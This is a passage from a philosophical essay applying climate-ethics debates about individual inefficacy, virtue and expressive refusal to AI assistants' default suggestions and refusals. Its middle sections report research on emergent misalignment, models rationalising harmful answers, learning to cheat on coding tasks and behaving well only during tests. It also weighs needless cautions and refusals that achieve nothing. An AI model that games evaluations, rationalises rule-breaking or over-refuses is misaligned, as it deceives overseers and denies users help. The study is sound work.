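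Kantian ethics judges the principle behind an act and forbids treating people merely as a means. This is hard to apply to emissions because they are a by-product. The Sunday driver isn't using flood victims to achieve anything, and the drive would be just as enjoyable if the car emitted nothing. Sandler notes that factory farming, by contrast, does treat animals as a means. A Kantian who includes animals could therefore object to some beef recipes without mentioning the climate.

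Sandler, like Nefsky, thinks political action faces the same problem. A duty to campaign for better laws also doesn't tell people what to do about their own emissions in the meantime.

Sandler's solution has two levels. A trait is a virtue to the extent that having it generally promotes the good, and an act is right to the extent that it is virtuous. Consequences matter when we assess the trait, but we don't have to calculate them again for each act. If indifference to other people's welfare generally does harm, it is a vice, and a car trip that shows such indifference is at least presumptively wrong, even if that trip makes no difference and everyone else is driving too.

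A driver who excuses a trip because it makes no difference to the climate could excuse their indifference the same way, since one person's indifference also has little effect. Sandler accepts that even a lifetime of one person's emissions is usually inconsequential. The trait looks harmful mainly when we add up the effects of everyone who has it. Sandler leaves open whether we should assess a trait in the actual world or in one where all the relevant people have it. If we assess it in the actual world, the driver can say that becoming less indifferent would change nothing.

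An assistant's developer can't say that its choice makes no difference. If training gives a model a trait, all its instances have it, so the trait's effects across millions of conversations result from one developer's decision. Sandler's argument therefore works better for an assistant than for a driver, although it is less needed there. In a 2009 footnote, Sandler exempts from the problem people with great authority, such as presidents and popes, and those who "create and disseminate significantly powerful relevant technologies". The latter description fits a large AI developer rather well.

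The philosopher Dominic Lenzi separates blame from effects more sharply in *How should we respond to climate change?* (2022). As Galvagni explains, Lenzi thinks we can blame people without a causal account of what each contributed. For Lenzi, it is enough that characteristic ways of living can produce climate harms, and that failing to do what we can reflects vices such as callousness or indifference.

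This fits how people talk, since they are more likely to call the Sunday driver selfish than to accuse him of causing a flood. But it doesn't show that the driver is selfish. Suppose a driver has read the arguments, honestly concluded that the drive harms nobody, and spent Saturday campaigning for a carbon tax. To call this driver indifferent, we need a reason to think a caring person would stay at home, and the obvious reason is that driving does harm.

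An assistant's policy provides the missing reason. It is a characteristic way of acting whose effects the developer can estimate. If the developer knows that the policy causes serious harm and could easily change it but doesn't, the developer is indifferent in the ordinary sense. We can then blame the developer for the harm as well as for the indifference.

### Virtue as a means and virtue as basic

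Jamieson treats green virtues as a means to good outcomes. Galvagni calls this kind of view virtue consequentialism and contrasts it with virtue ethics, which treats virtue as basic. In virtue ethics, a trait can be a virtue because it expresses a good state of mind, even if it doesn't reliably do any good.

Galvagni describes a case from Thomas Hill in which a wealthy man buys a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree, cuts everything down, and covers the yard with asphalt. He prefers the new view, and nobody else is worse off. Hill thinks we might not call this wrong, but we would still suspect that something was wrong with the man. If virtue is basic, his lack of humility before nature can be a flaw even if it never hurts anyone. To call it a flaw, a virtue consequentialist has to say that people with this trait tend to do damage elsewhere.

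A policy's effects can make virtue redundant only if virtue is a means to good outcomes. A developer that sees green virtues this way should compare them with plain rules and drop them if the rules work better. If virtue matters in itself, a reason of character applies to a single conversation as much as to seven billion, but only if the assistant has a character in the relevant sense.

### Are green virtues practical?

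Even utilitarians may doubt that virtue is a good tool. Wündisch (2013), in *Green Votes not Green Virtues*, raises three objections to Jamieson's proposal: non-contingent green virtues are highly implausible, they would take too long to instil, and they are too inflexible for a problem with so much scientific uncertainty. Wündisch recommends voting for green policies and using state sanctions instead.

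The objection about time is hard to answer in the human case. Galvagni estimates that spreading new virtues through a population would probably take a few generations. The virtue theorist Sophie-Grace Chappell (not the Chappell who replied to Nefsky) calls this the timescale objection and admits she has no solution. Jason Kawall replies that only virtuous people will push institutions to change. Galvagni doubts this, because a selfish person might vote green out of fear that climate change will spoil their old age.

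A developer can retrain a model and replace the old version in every new conversation without waiting for generations. This removes most of the timescale objection, provided that training can instil the trait at all.

Non-contingent virtues may also be less implausible in an assistant than in a person. People find it hard to keep taking the train while their neighbours fly, partly because they are giving something up. An assistant doesn't eat the dinners it suggests, so it doesn't give up beef by suggesting something else. If its restraint fails, the more likely cause is that developers also train it to be helpful and users keep asking for beef.

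Inflexibility, however, could be worse in a model than in a person. Suppose a government puts a binding cap on emissions from cattle, so that any emissions one buyer avoids go to someone else. A diner who reads about the cap can stop worrying about beef, but a model with a trained aversion to beef might go on steering 20 million dinner conversations a day until its developer updated it. Jamieson does want patterns of behaviour to respond to changing circumstances, a requirement called non-complacency, and Sandler thinks the virtues can include such responsiveness. For an assistant, much of this responsiveness has to come from its developer, who must keep checking whether the trait still does any good.

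Dieveney (2024), in *The Utilitarian's Global Warming Problem*, argues that utilitarians should encourage people to adopt a green social identity instead of green virtues. Someone with a green identity might take the train because that is what people like them do. Dieveney argues that this approach fits utilitarianism better and, judging by recent social science, is much more likely to cut emissions substantially.

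That motive could be powerful, but it seems to depend on other people. If the rest of the group starts flying again, "people like us take the train" stops being true, which is when Jamieson wants restraint to hold. The two proposals may still be compatible. Some psychologists have found that situations predict behaviour better than character does, and Jamieson replies that the green virtues needn't be purely internal to a person. Belonging to a green group could help sustain those virtues.

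It is less clear what group an assistant would identify with. Its developer probably wouldn't want it to copy rival assistants, and Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that changing what a model takes itself to be can change its attitude to copying itself. Social identity could even work against the lentil default, because an assistant that people saw as green might attract users who already eat lentils and lose the beef eaters whose dinners it could have changed.

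### Is an assistant in a different world?

Jamieson describes billions of people who choose separately, can't measure their own effects and can't set a policy for everyone. The appeal to virtue gives them a reason to hold back even when their actions seem to have no effect, keeps their restraint steady when others don't hold back, and lets them act without calculating effects.

A large developer rarely needs an appeal to virtue to make up for a seeming lack of effects, because the 219,000 tonnes, or whatever remains of them after replacement, already give it a reason to act. But if a start-up's assistant answers 2,000 dinner questions a day, the same change of default saves only about 22 tonnes a year. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, put the world's average carbon footprint at around 6 tonnes per person, so the start-up's saving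 is about equal to the emissions of four average people. Someone who thinks that four people's emissions make no difference should accept that the start-up's saving makes none either.

Even a million refusals can also have no effect, if everything the assistant refuses is supplied from elsewhere. Dividing up responsibility differently would not change that. Sandberg (2011), in *My Emissions Make No Difference*, discusses websites that divide a flight's emissions by the number of passengers. This makes each passenger responsible for about 250 kg of emissions on a return trip from Stockholm to Paris, even if the plane would have flown without them.

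Sandberg rejects this way of counting with an example from Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. A hundred miners are trapped, and four rescuers can save them all. You could be the fourth, but someone else will step in if you aren't. You could instead save ten other miners on your own. Claiming a share of the group rescue would credit you with at least twenty lives, so joining the group would look better, but the ten other miners would die needlessly. A developer that claimed credit for every beef recipe it refused would make the same mistake, and might neglect changing a default in a way that would actually reduce emissions.

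Virtue may be the only remaining reason for restraint where replacement is complete, which is a much smaller role than it has for the Sunday driver.

### When others defect

Other instances of the same model are unlikely to defect as other drivers might, because one developer trains them all and their choices are correlated. An instance could still conclude that it should abandon a good policy, as the causal reasoner did in the threshold case. A disposition to follow the policy without guessing what the other instances are doing would prevent that.

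Such a disposition would do harm if nobody kept track of how many other instances were working for steakhouses. Keeping track is the developer's job, so it makes sense for the developer's choice of policy, but not the instance's behaviour within a conversation, to depend on what others do.

A developer who decides by calculating consequences can still make lentils the default, because that does some good whatever rival assistants do. But refusals may work only if every assistant refuses, and no one trains rival assistants to follow the same policy.

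Suppose five developers are each considering whether to refuse a certain kind of request. Each refusal makes that developer's users one point worse off. If all five refuse, the harm falls by 10 points, for a net gain of five. If even one still answers, users go there and the harm stays the same. Suppose each developer thinks every rival has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all four rivals refuse is then about 6%, so a developer's own refusal would reduce the harm by only about 0.6 points on average, less than the one point its users would lose. All five therefore answer. Refusing would be worthwhile only if each developer thought every rival had at least about a 56% chance of refusing.

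Jamieson's argument applies here, since five developers with a non-contingent virtue would refuse and gain the five points. But if one of the five will never refuse, the other four each lose a point and gain nothing. The developers also have options that billions of drivers lack. They can test each other's assistants by asking them questions, and one developer could refuse for a three-month trial and continue only if the others followed. That would give the others a reason to follow, which unconditional refusal wouldn't. A government could also require all five to refuse, as Wündisch would probably prefer. With so few decision-makers, restraint may work better if it depends on what others do.

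### Who does the calculating?

Jamieson wants people to rely on character instead of "moral mathematics", but acknowledges James Griffin's point that some of the mathematics is still needed to work out which traits lead to good outcomes. No one is in charge of doing this for a whole society, but a developer can do it for a model by trying several defaults on a sample of conversations and measuring what happens.

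Setting a default is a single act with large effects, so the developer is in the kind of situation where Jamieson recommends looking closely at individual acts. Calculating each time is still a bad idea for an instance, which can't work out the policy's effects between a user's question and its reply. It therefore needs a rule or a trained disposition in place of calculation.

Sandler thinks a utilitarian can't combine these two outlooks without contradiction, because every act that affects the climate can also be judged simply as an act. If the best act is to go for the drive and the best trait would keep the driver at home, utilitarianism supports both verdicts and doesn't rank them. An assistant could face a similar conflict near a threshold, where the best single reply is to suggest beef and the best policy is to suggest lentils more often. In practice, the developer's guidance can take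 priority, since the developer sees the whole policy and has authority over it. That settles what the instance should do, but Sandler could fairly say that it doesn't settle which verdict is morally right.

Another reason people rely on virtue rather than calculation is that calculation often fails to motivate them. Voiron and Puumala distinguish the claim that individual emissions make no expected difference from people's belief in that claim. Disproving the claim might change the belief without changing what people do, because the harm can still seem trivial compared with the pleasure of driving or eating meat.

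Voiron and Puumala consider a drastic solution based on the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's idea that morality may sometimes require secrecy. Consequentialists could promote principles they don't believe, such as "minimise your emissions whether or not it makes a difference", and hide their real reasoning. Voiron and Puumala conclude that this can work, but that it somewhat weakens consequentialism as a theory.

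A developer has little reason to do the same by training a model to believe that every reply has a noticeable effect on the climate. The model has no taste for beef, so it lacks the driver's motive to ignore small harms, and the developer can give it the true estimate for the whole policy. The model might also repeat the false belief to users, and one of them could reply with Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about the Sunday drive. If the model's restraint depended on that belief, a good argument could remove it. A model that holds back because of the policy's total effect can agree that its own reply changes almost nothing and still suggest lentils instead of beef.

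### When individual and collective verdicts differ

Chappell, who defended the expected-effect argument against Nefsky, doubts that inefficacy alone is a problem for theories that judge acts by their effects. If you really can't do any good, it is sensible not to bother, as such a theory implies. The theory has a problem only if everyone who follows it acts correctly by its standards and together they produce a result that is bad by those same standards.

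The relevant group is the people who follow the theory, not everyone who contributes to the harm. Suppose a supplier's buffer will absorb any boycott of fewer than 1,000 people. If only 300 people would join for moral reasons, they can't achieve anything together, so the verdict for both the individual and the group is that they don't need to boycott. If 2,000 would join, none of them can be very confident that the buffer will hold. Chappell finds no mismatch in the case of the massaged torturers either, because if each press of the button is acceptable under a theory, so is the total.

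Most of the recipe arithmetic fits Chappell's view, since the number of replies didn't change whether restraint was worthwhile. The threshold case is harder to dismiss, because 10,000 causal reasoners can all follow the same theory correctly and together miss out on 10,000 points.

Judging the policy removes the gap between individual and collective verdicts, because the developer sets the 52% lentil rate for all instances in one choice.

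But the gap can reappear between companies. Each of the five developers in the refusal case may judge its own policy correctly, given what it believes about its rivals, and all five may still miss the gain from refusing together. Better information, a trial period or a law would help. If one of the five were certain never to refuse, there would be no gap, because the other four couldn't achieve anything even together. Anyone who still thought those four should refuse would have to treat virtue as basic or care about what refusing expresses.

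### Choosing the best rule

A developer could try to do without virtue by choosing the rules with the best results. This resembles rule consequentialism, according to which an act is right if it follows the best code of rules. In Brad Hooker's version, the best code is the one that would have the best consequences if people generally internalized it. Voiron and Puumala point out that inefficacy is not a problem for this theory, because it can require people to cut their emissions whether or not one person's cut makes a difference.

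Among humans, general internalization of a rule is mostly hypothetical, and a rule that would work well if everyone accepted it may achieve nothing when only 5% do. A developer's rule can actually spread through all its own instances, but not to rivals. If "generally" covers only the developer's own instances, the theory is much the same as ordinary consequentialism applied to the act of setting a policy. If it covers every assistant, the theory may require each of the five developers to refuse even when the others won't. That brings back non-contingency, along with the risk of giving up something for no benefit.

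Rules also don't settle every case. According to a review of Sandler's earlier book *Character and Environment*, he argues that rule consequentialism turns into plain consequentialism when its rules conflict. Sandler concludes that every ethical theory needs good judgment about particular situations.

Suppose the rule is to list lentils first whenever a user hasn't asked for a particular ingredient. Someone asks for a dinner idea and mentions that their freezer has broken and three kilos of mince are thawing. If the assistant follows the rule, the mince could be thrown away, even though the emissions from producing it have already happened. An assistant disposed to avoid needless harm would suggest a large pot of chilli. The developer could write an exception for thawing meat, but the next user might be allergic to lentils or have only ten minutes to cook. A disposition is useful because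 nobody can write all the exceptions in advance.

Attfield (2023), in *Virtues and Value*, gives virtue this kind of supporting role. He holds that genuine virtues are valuable because acting on them normally does good, and he uses virtue theory to fill a gap in practice-consequentialism, which favours the practices with the best results. The two approaches are hard to separate in any case. Sandler notes that Hooker's theory already counts as virtue-oriented if internalizing a rule means acquiring a character trait. A developer may then be choosing between training a narrow habit, such as listing lentils first, and a broad one, such as caring about waste and distant harm.

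The broad habit works better for the mince, but a model that cares about distant harm might also add unwanted cautions to answers about flights or heating. On the earlier figures, the lentil default saves about $44 million worth of emissions a year, and a caution that takes five seconds to read costs 2.8 cents of someone's time. At 2.5 billion messages a day, one needless caution in every 580 messages would cancel the entire saving. A developer that trains the broad habit therefore has to check the model's answers on those topics as well as its answers about dinner.

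## Can an assistant's character give it a reason to hold back?

People often refuse to do things because of their character, even when refusing achieves nothing. Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to write a fake five-star review. Millions of fake reviews make it hard to trust any review, but one more changes almost nothing, and if the assistant refuses, a rival assistant will write it within a minute. A person who refused might say that writing the review would show dishonesty, that it would make them more dishonest, or that they want no part in it. These are separate reasons, and not all of them apply to an assistant.

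### Three reasons people give

Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, discusses a man who covered a garden and an old avocado tree with asphalt because he wanted more sun and less mowing. Hill asks, "What sort of person would do a thing like that?" rather than trying to prove that the man acted wrongly. He compares the man to a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother until he inherits her money, then secretly spits on her grave, which may harm nobody and violate no rights. If the grandson asked why he shouldn't do it, Hill thinks the more fitting reply would be to tell him to consider what sort of person he is.

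Hill argues that indifference to plants is often a sign that someone lacks the traits from which humility and gratitude usually develop. He doesn't think it proves a lack of virtue. Someone who has studied biology and astronomy may still regard a forest as a mere resource. The argument depends on human traits coming in clusters, and we can't assume that a model's traits cluster in the same way.

Character also develops through what people do. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies Aristotle's account of this to AI. On that account, a virtue is a stable disposition that grows with practice, as people become courageous by repeatedly facing fear. Someone who does the right thing while longing to do otherwise is not yet virtuous, because a virtuous person's feelings no longer conflict with acting well. So a Sunday drive might matter even if its emissions don't, because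 each drive could make the driver care a little less about the next one.

The wish to have no part in something is clearest in Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist offered a job researching chemical weapons. In the original version, which appears in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, George's family needs the money and his replacement would do the research with greater zeal, so refusing makes things slightly worse. Williams still rejects the utilitarian answer that George should take the job. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams objects that other people's plans can then force George to abandon a conviction on which he has built his life. That would be an attack on his integrity, by which Williams means acting from the commitments that are most deeply one's own.

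Integrity isn't always enough reason to hold back. Williams also imagines Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but says that asking only the utilitarian's questions can't establish this.

### What one reply reveals

An act can reveal a fault without giving anyone a reason to avoid the act. If the grandson holds back from spitting only to avoid revealing his contempt, he is as contemptuous as before, just as someone in the smoking problem who gives up cigarettes still has the gene. His contempt gives him a reason to change and other people a reason to be wary of him.

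An assistant's developer is in the best position to use this evidence. One fake review is weak evidence, because it could come from a model that writes them nine times in ten or one that writes them once in fifty. But the developer can send the same request 1,000 times and count the fake reviews, which nobody can do with a person. The developer can also vary the request. If the model writes fake reviews for cafés but never for doctors, "dishonest" is too broad a description of it.

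Asking a model about its character is a poor substitute for counting how often it behaves harmfully. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad behaviour, including insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as harmful, but others identified as well-behaved AI systems.

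### Why practice doesn't change an assistant

A person who writes one fake review may find the next one easier, but an assistant's weights stay the same however many it writes. If the next café owner sends the same request in a new conversation, the assistant is as likely to comply as before. An assistant that has just written four fake reviews may write a fifth more readily in the same conversation, but that tendency ends when the conversation does.

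Some assistants keep notes about past conversations. Zare doubts that these notes provide the continuity that forms character, because they may only add text to the prompt without changing how the system evaluates anything. Zare suggests checking whether past interactions change an agent's behaviour even when the relevant memory is not in its prompt. An assistant with fixed weights and a separate file of notes would fail that test.

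Replies can form lasting habits if the developer trains the model on them. Zare points out that reinforcement learning changes a model's dispositions, as practice changes a person's, but that the result depends on what is rewarded. A child whose parents praise honesty may come to care about the truth or may only learn what pleases them. Similarly, rewarding whatever evaluators approve of can teach a model to flatter. The reason from habit therefore applies mainly to the people who decide which replies to reward. An instance writing the café's review has this reason only if its reply might be used in later training.

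### How narrow lessons spread

Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others, as when practice at the copies' dilemma changed Kimi's views on decision theory. In the best-known example, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a small set of examples of code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

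*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and the broad bad behaviour largely disappeared. A model might learn from the code without that label that it is the sort of assistant that sabotages its users, which is close to the inference Hill draws from the garden.

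The later paper supports this explanation. It identified a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and was common to four unrelated kinds of bad example. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that fine-tuning raised misbehaviour to as much as 45.4%. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question and cites evidence that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

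Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so developers can often avoid it by stopping earlier. In tests with medical data, stopping early kept the effect from spreading to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. But larger models were more susceptible, so results from small open models might understate the risk for a large commercial assistant.

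### Teaching good conduct on one subject

Good conduct can spread too. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its answers in their safety tests were harmful. They then had a second model rewrite such answers to fit one of four constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics or subordination to humans.

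Each new version of Mistral learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. The other 500 covered many kinds of harmful request in the broad versions and only one kind, either harassment or illegal acts, in the narrow versions. The researchers removed overlapping examples, so the harassment set contained nothing about weapons.

Even the worst narrow version reduced harmful answers by about 56 percentage points on a test covering many kinds of harm. The model could simply have learned to refuse, but Del Pinal and colleagues also asked each version whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics. The consequentialist versions agreed with utilitarian statements more than the others did, and the Kantian versions favoured statements about duty. Examples about harassment or crime apparently affected how the models answered general questions about right and wrong.

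The lessons in character spread unevenly. The constitution based on virtue produced the safest model when the examples were varied, but the consequentialist one did best when all the examples were about harassment. Endorsing virtue was a poor test because the original model already did so. The subordinate versions adopted their expected outlook less clearly than the others. The experiment shows that lessons in character can spread, but because all the versions came from one small model, it doesn't show how far they would spread in a commercial assistant.

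### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a trained character can withstand rewards for bad behaviour. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, to favour America and to prefer six particular cheeses, made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

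They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers, but only when the request was rewritten as a maths problem. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% after 60 rounds. The character-trained models reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up by round 120. When training also continued to reward the five rules on some other prompts, the rate reached only 65% at round 120. The delay didn't depend on the rule against harm, because the rate took about as long to rise in a model that had never learned that rule.

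The character-trained models seemed to remember their rules but find reasons not to follow them. Their written reasoning included a claim that the rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the reasoning was that a shiv was "just a small weapon", which is rather like the diner's excuse that one beef dinner is too small to matter. Zare considers recognizing what a situation calls for to be part of practical wisdom, and these models failed to do that even though they could still recite the rule.

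Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. This is discouraging for developers who hope that understanding the rules will protect a model better than instructions alone, although Khursheed and colleagues cite other experiments in which explanations did help.

The damage spread only partly. The models became barely more willing to answer direct harmful requests, and extreme misbehaviour like that in the 2025 experiment stayed near zero. Lying increased in the original model but hardly at all in the character-trained ones. But every model took harmful actions more often in a test where it worked as an autonomous agent. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on these, but on very different written tasks they cheated only about half as often as the original model.

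The harmful answers may have spread so little partly because Khursheed and colleagues penalized harmful answers to plain requests, which taught the models where to stop. A developer who accidentally rewarded rule-breaking might include no such penalty. The study also tested only one size of model and gave each constitution a single training run.

### When character becomes a matter of effects

Suppose a developer allows fake reviews and rewards its model for writing convincing ones. If every user could have got the review elsewhere, the reviews do no additional harm. But suppose this training also makes the model deceive its own user in one extra message per million. With 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 2,500 extra deceptive answers a day. These users weren't looking for deception and wouldn't have gone to a rival to get it, so the harm to them is additional.

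This gives the developer a strong reason to be careful, but the reason is now about effects, since the change in character is how the permission causes harm. It also depends on the rate of extra deception, which nobody knows. If the rate were one per million messages, a developer would have to check about three million messages for a 95% chance of catching even one.

Williams complained in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* that utilitarians often invoke remote effects on thin evidence when they want to reach the respectable answer. His example was the claim that telling one lie weakens everyone's disposition to tell the truth. A developer can test for such effects by training two copies of a model, one with the fake reviews and one without, and comparing them on everything else. If millions of test messages show no difference, the developer has much less reason to worry about the model's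 character.

The developer could also try to stop the permission from spreading. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. This makes the bad answer less surprising, so training may put less pressure on the model to change in general. For example, a developer might label each fake review as a sample for testing a spam filter, as Betley and colleagues labelled the insecure code as course material.

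Inoculation may not be a complete fix. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models in which it hid the broader misbehaviour from general tests, but the misbehaviour still appeared on prompts resembling the training. The paper also builds on a finding that training a model on faulty maths solutions can make it more inclined towards evil, so the subject of the training may be a poor guide to its other effects.

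Suppose that a model permitted to write fake reviews stays scrupulous about everything else, and that its reviews change nothing because rivals would have written the same ones. The reason from habit no longer applies, since the model's other behaviour doesn't get worse, but Hill's reaction still could. A grandson who is kind to everyone alive still shows contempt when he spits on the grave. To criticise the model in the same way, we would have to think that it has contempt for the people its reviews mislead, or at least that it lacks a concern for them that it could have had.

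### Does a model have a character?

Zare argues that current language models don't have character in the full sense, because character belongs to a continuing agent with something at stake. A robot's low battery limits what it can do next, whereas a model can ignore a sentence about a low battery. The agent must also carry its past forward as its own, whereas a chatbot can write a moving apology without taking any regret into its next conversation. Finally, the agent needs a sense of itself that ties this past to lasting values.

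Zare also cites research in which models' expressed values became less stable as conversations grew longer, and in which researchers adjusted a model's traits by changing its internal activity. Zare concludes that a model's persona is something people can control, not a commitment that maintains itself. But being adjustable doesn't rule out character, since drugs and brain injuries can change a person's character too.

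Inconsistency is another reason for doubt. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models four moral dilemmas. For each dilemma they wrote three prompts appealing to duty, three to consequences and three to character, and looked for contradictions between answers to prompts of the same kind. In many cases they found none. The worst result was seven contradictory pairs out of nine (78%), for duty-based prompts about lying to a dying mother with dementia.

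That figure is less damning than it looks. One prompt presented the lie as a breach of duty, while another presented telling the truth as a failure to protect her, and many thoughtful people would also waver if questioned this way. The researchers also defined contradiction strictly, counting two answers as conflicting when one based the decision on motives and consequences and the other required weighing honesty against harm. When the prompts appealed to character, only 3 of 36 pairs conflicted, compared with 9 of 36 when they appealed to duty.

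How deep a trait goes may depend on the training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a model can learn to play a character fluently with surprisingly little change in what it internally treats as true, but that emergent misalignment changed what models treat as true well beyond the subject of the training. So a model that speaks like an honest person may only be playing one, but we can't assume that every trained trait is a performance.

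One reply to these doubts is that we can evaluate an assistant by its stable dispositions alone. Someone choosing an assistant for an elderly parent wants to know whether it will deceive them. If it tends to be truthful whatever the topic or wording, even under pressure, they have their answer, whether or not it has ever felt regret. Zare agrees that behavioural tests are indispensable but warns that different dispositions, including a habit of behaving well only during tests, can produce the same good answers. Zare suggests temporarily disturbing a model's internal state, then checking whether good behaviour returns without reminders. Even that would measure only stability, since a vicious disposition can be as stable as a virtuous one.

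Evaluating a model does not by itself show that the model has a reason of its own. We can call a knife blunt without thinking it has a reason to be sharp. Similarly, "dishonest" can accurately describe a model and give its developer a reason to retrain it, even if nothing matters to the model. If Zare is right, we should ask Hill's question about the developer instead. A company that trains an assistant to write fake reviews shows a lack of concern for the people who read them, even if those people would have read just as many fakes without it.

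### Clean hands

An assistant might still think that others may write fake reviews, but it won't. People who refuse on such grounds are often accused of caring more about keeping their own hands clean than about what happens to anyone else. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replies that this accusation assumes a particular motive. Self-indulgent people care more about being generous or pure, and enjoying that image of themselves, than about the people involved. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, if they abandon someone who depends on them because they like to think of themselves as serving humanity.

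Saying "not through me" doesn't show why someone is holding back. Williams thinks the words express no motive at all, since the speaker might be acting from fear, pride or a hatred of killing. A generous person usually just wants to help, without reasoning from the premise "I am generous".

An assistant may have no self-image to protect, in which case it can't be self-indulgent in this sense. It may have no integrity to protect either. For Williams, people have integrity when they genuinely care about something and have the strength to live accordingly, so it isn't a separate motive that someone could learn. If an assistant cares about nothing, writing the review betrays no commitment. But an assistant could in principle care about the readers of reviews and have no interest in its own purity. It would then have integrity without being self-indulgent.

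Even so, its claim to refuse would be weaker than George's. Williams objects that utilitarianism lets other people's projects determine what George does. An assistant's job is largely to carry out other people's projects, so it isn't harmed when they shape its replies. A developer may still want the assistant to have firm commitments to protect other people. In the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues, the constitution that told the model to take its goals from humans produced the least safe of the four broad versions.

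An assistant also gives up less by refusing than George does. Williams suggests that making a large personal sacrifice helps to answer the charge of self-indulgence, and George gives up a salary that his family needs. When an assistant refuses, the user is the one who loses out, and the developer has a reputation to protect. Suppose the café owner responds to a refusal by paying a service that posts fifty fake reviews instead of one. A developer that is content with this result because its own product wasn't involved is open to the charge of self-indulgence, whether or not the model is.

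Williams admits that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict the available choices. The assistant has other options besides writing the fake review or sending the café owner away. It can briefly explain that customers rely on reviews being real, and offer to write a message inviting recent customers to leave a review. If the owner accepts, they stop looking for a fake review, which a bare refusal would not have achieved.

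## What does restraint express when an assistant shows it to millions of users?

If the assistant refuses to write the café owner's fake review, the owner learns that it won't help deceive customers, even if a rival assistant writes the review a minute later. Anyone who thinks this is worth conveying, whatever happens to the review, has an expressive reason to refuse, which is a reason based on what an act communicates or stands for, apart from its effects. People act on such reasons when they stand in silence for the dead or decline to shake a dictator's hand. An assistant would act on them in millions of conversations, most of them with people who wanted a piece of text rather than a statement.

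### Acts that stand for something

Hill's *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979) is about people who see a serious injustice and have no reasonable hope of stopping it. Protesting may be risky for them and may do others as much harm as good. Some people think they should still speak up, because "One cannot stand silently by." Others think such a protest is a foolish gesture by someone who wants to look morally pure. Hill finds the sceptics' view easy to understand, since they judge speech, like any other act, by its probable consequences. Defenders of the protest have to say what besides its consequences could count in its favour.

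Robert Nozick offered an answer in the lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991). Ordinary decision theory values an act for what it causes or might cause. Nozick added symbolic utility, the value an act gets from what it symbolizes. One sign of it is that people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't work. Nozick suggested that some drug enforcement might persist because it symbolizes reducing drug use. Symbolic utility also doesn't follow the formula for expected effects, since an act with a one-tenth chance of achieving a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and may have none. So we can't simply add a term for it to the earlier sums about lentils.

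Nozick also explained how one act can stand for many. Someone who adopts the principle "never eat snacks between meals" ties this snack to every future snack, which makes this one easier to resist. Breaking the principle once makes further lapses more likely and gives the person reason to expect them. A model's replies all come from the same weights, so they are connected without anyone adopting a principle.

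But some good policies can't work as principles. Nozick observed that principles apply to all cases of a kind, and that nobody has a principle of doing something 15% of the time. In the earlier threshold case, suggesting lentils 52% of the time gave the best total, but that policy would make no sense to anyone as a stand against beef.

*A Logic of Expressive Choice* (Schuessler 2000) uses a similar idea to explain why people vote when one vote almost never matters. Mueller's 2001 review describes the book's main analogy, a jukebox in a Boston restaurant. Customers choose songs privately, and the machine plays each song only once however many people pick it. They still pay, because they like to be associated with their song even if someone else has already chosen it. Mueller wonders why only about half of eligible Americans vote if voting is like this.

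Jamieson suggests that Schuessler's distinction between the expressive value of a choice and its outcome value may help explain our intuitions about harms that would happen anyway. He notes that Hill wrote mostly about obviously malevolent conduct, whereas the acts behind environmental change seem innocent. Most people would immediately understand why an assistant refused to write a fake review, but many would think it had malfunctioned if it refused to give them a recipe for beef stew.

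### Complicity without making a difference

People who avoid a company's products often say they don't want to be complicit, even if they accept that one purchase changes nothing. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, asks whether this makes sense. In one example, Carla sees a beautiful dress in a national chain store and discovers that child slaves made it. Suppose a million other people buy one, and the chain would stop stocking such dresses only if it had fewer than 10,000 buyers a year, so Carla's purchase makes no difference.

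Katz argues that the shopper would still contribute. Like the sixth person pushing the car off the cliff, she can help to cause a wrong that would have happened without her. Some philosophers think she is complicit because she joins in a group action with the chain or its other customers. Katz rejects this because the shopper just wants a dress and doesn't share a goal with them.

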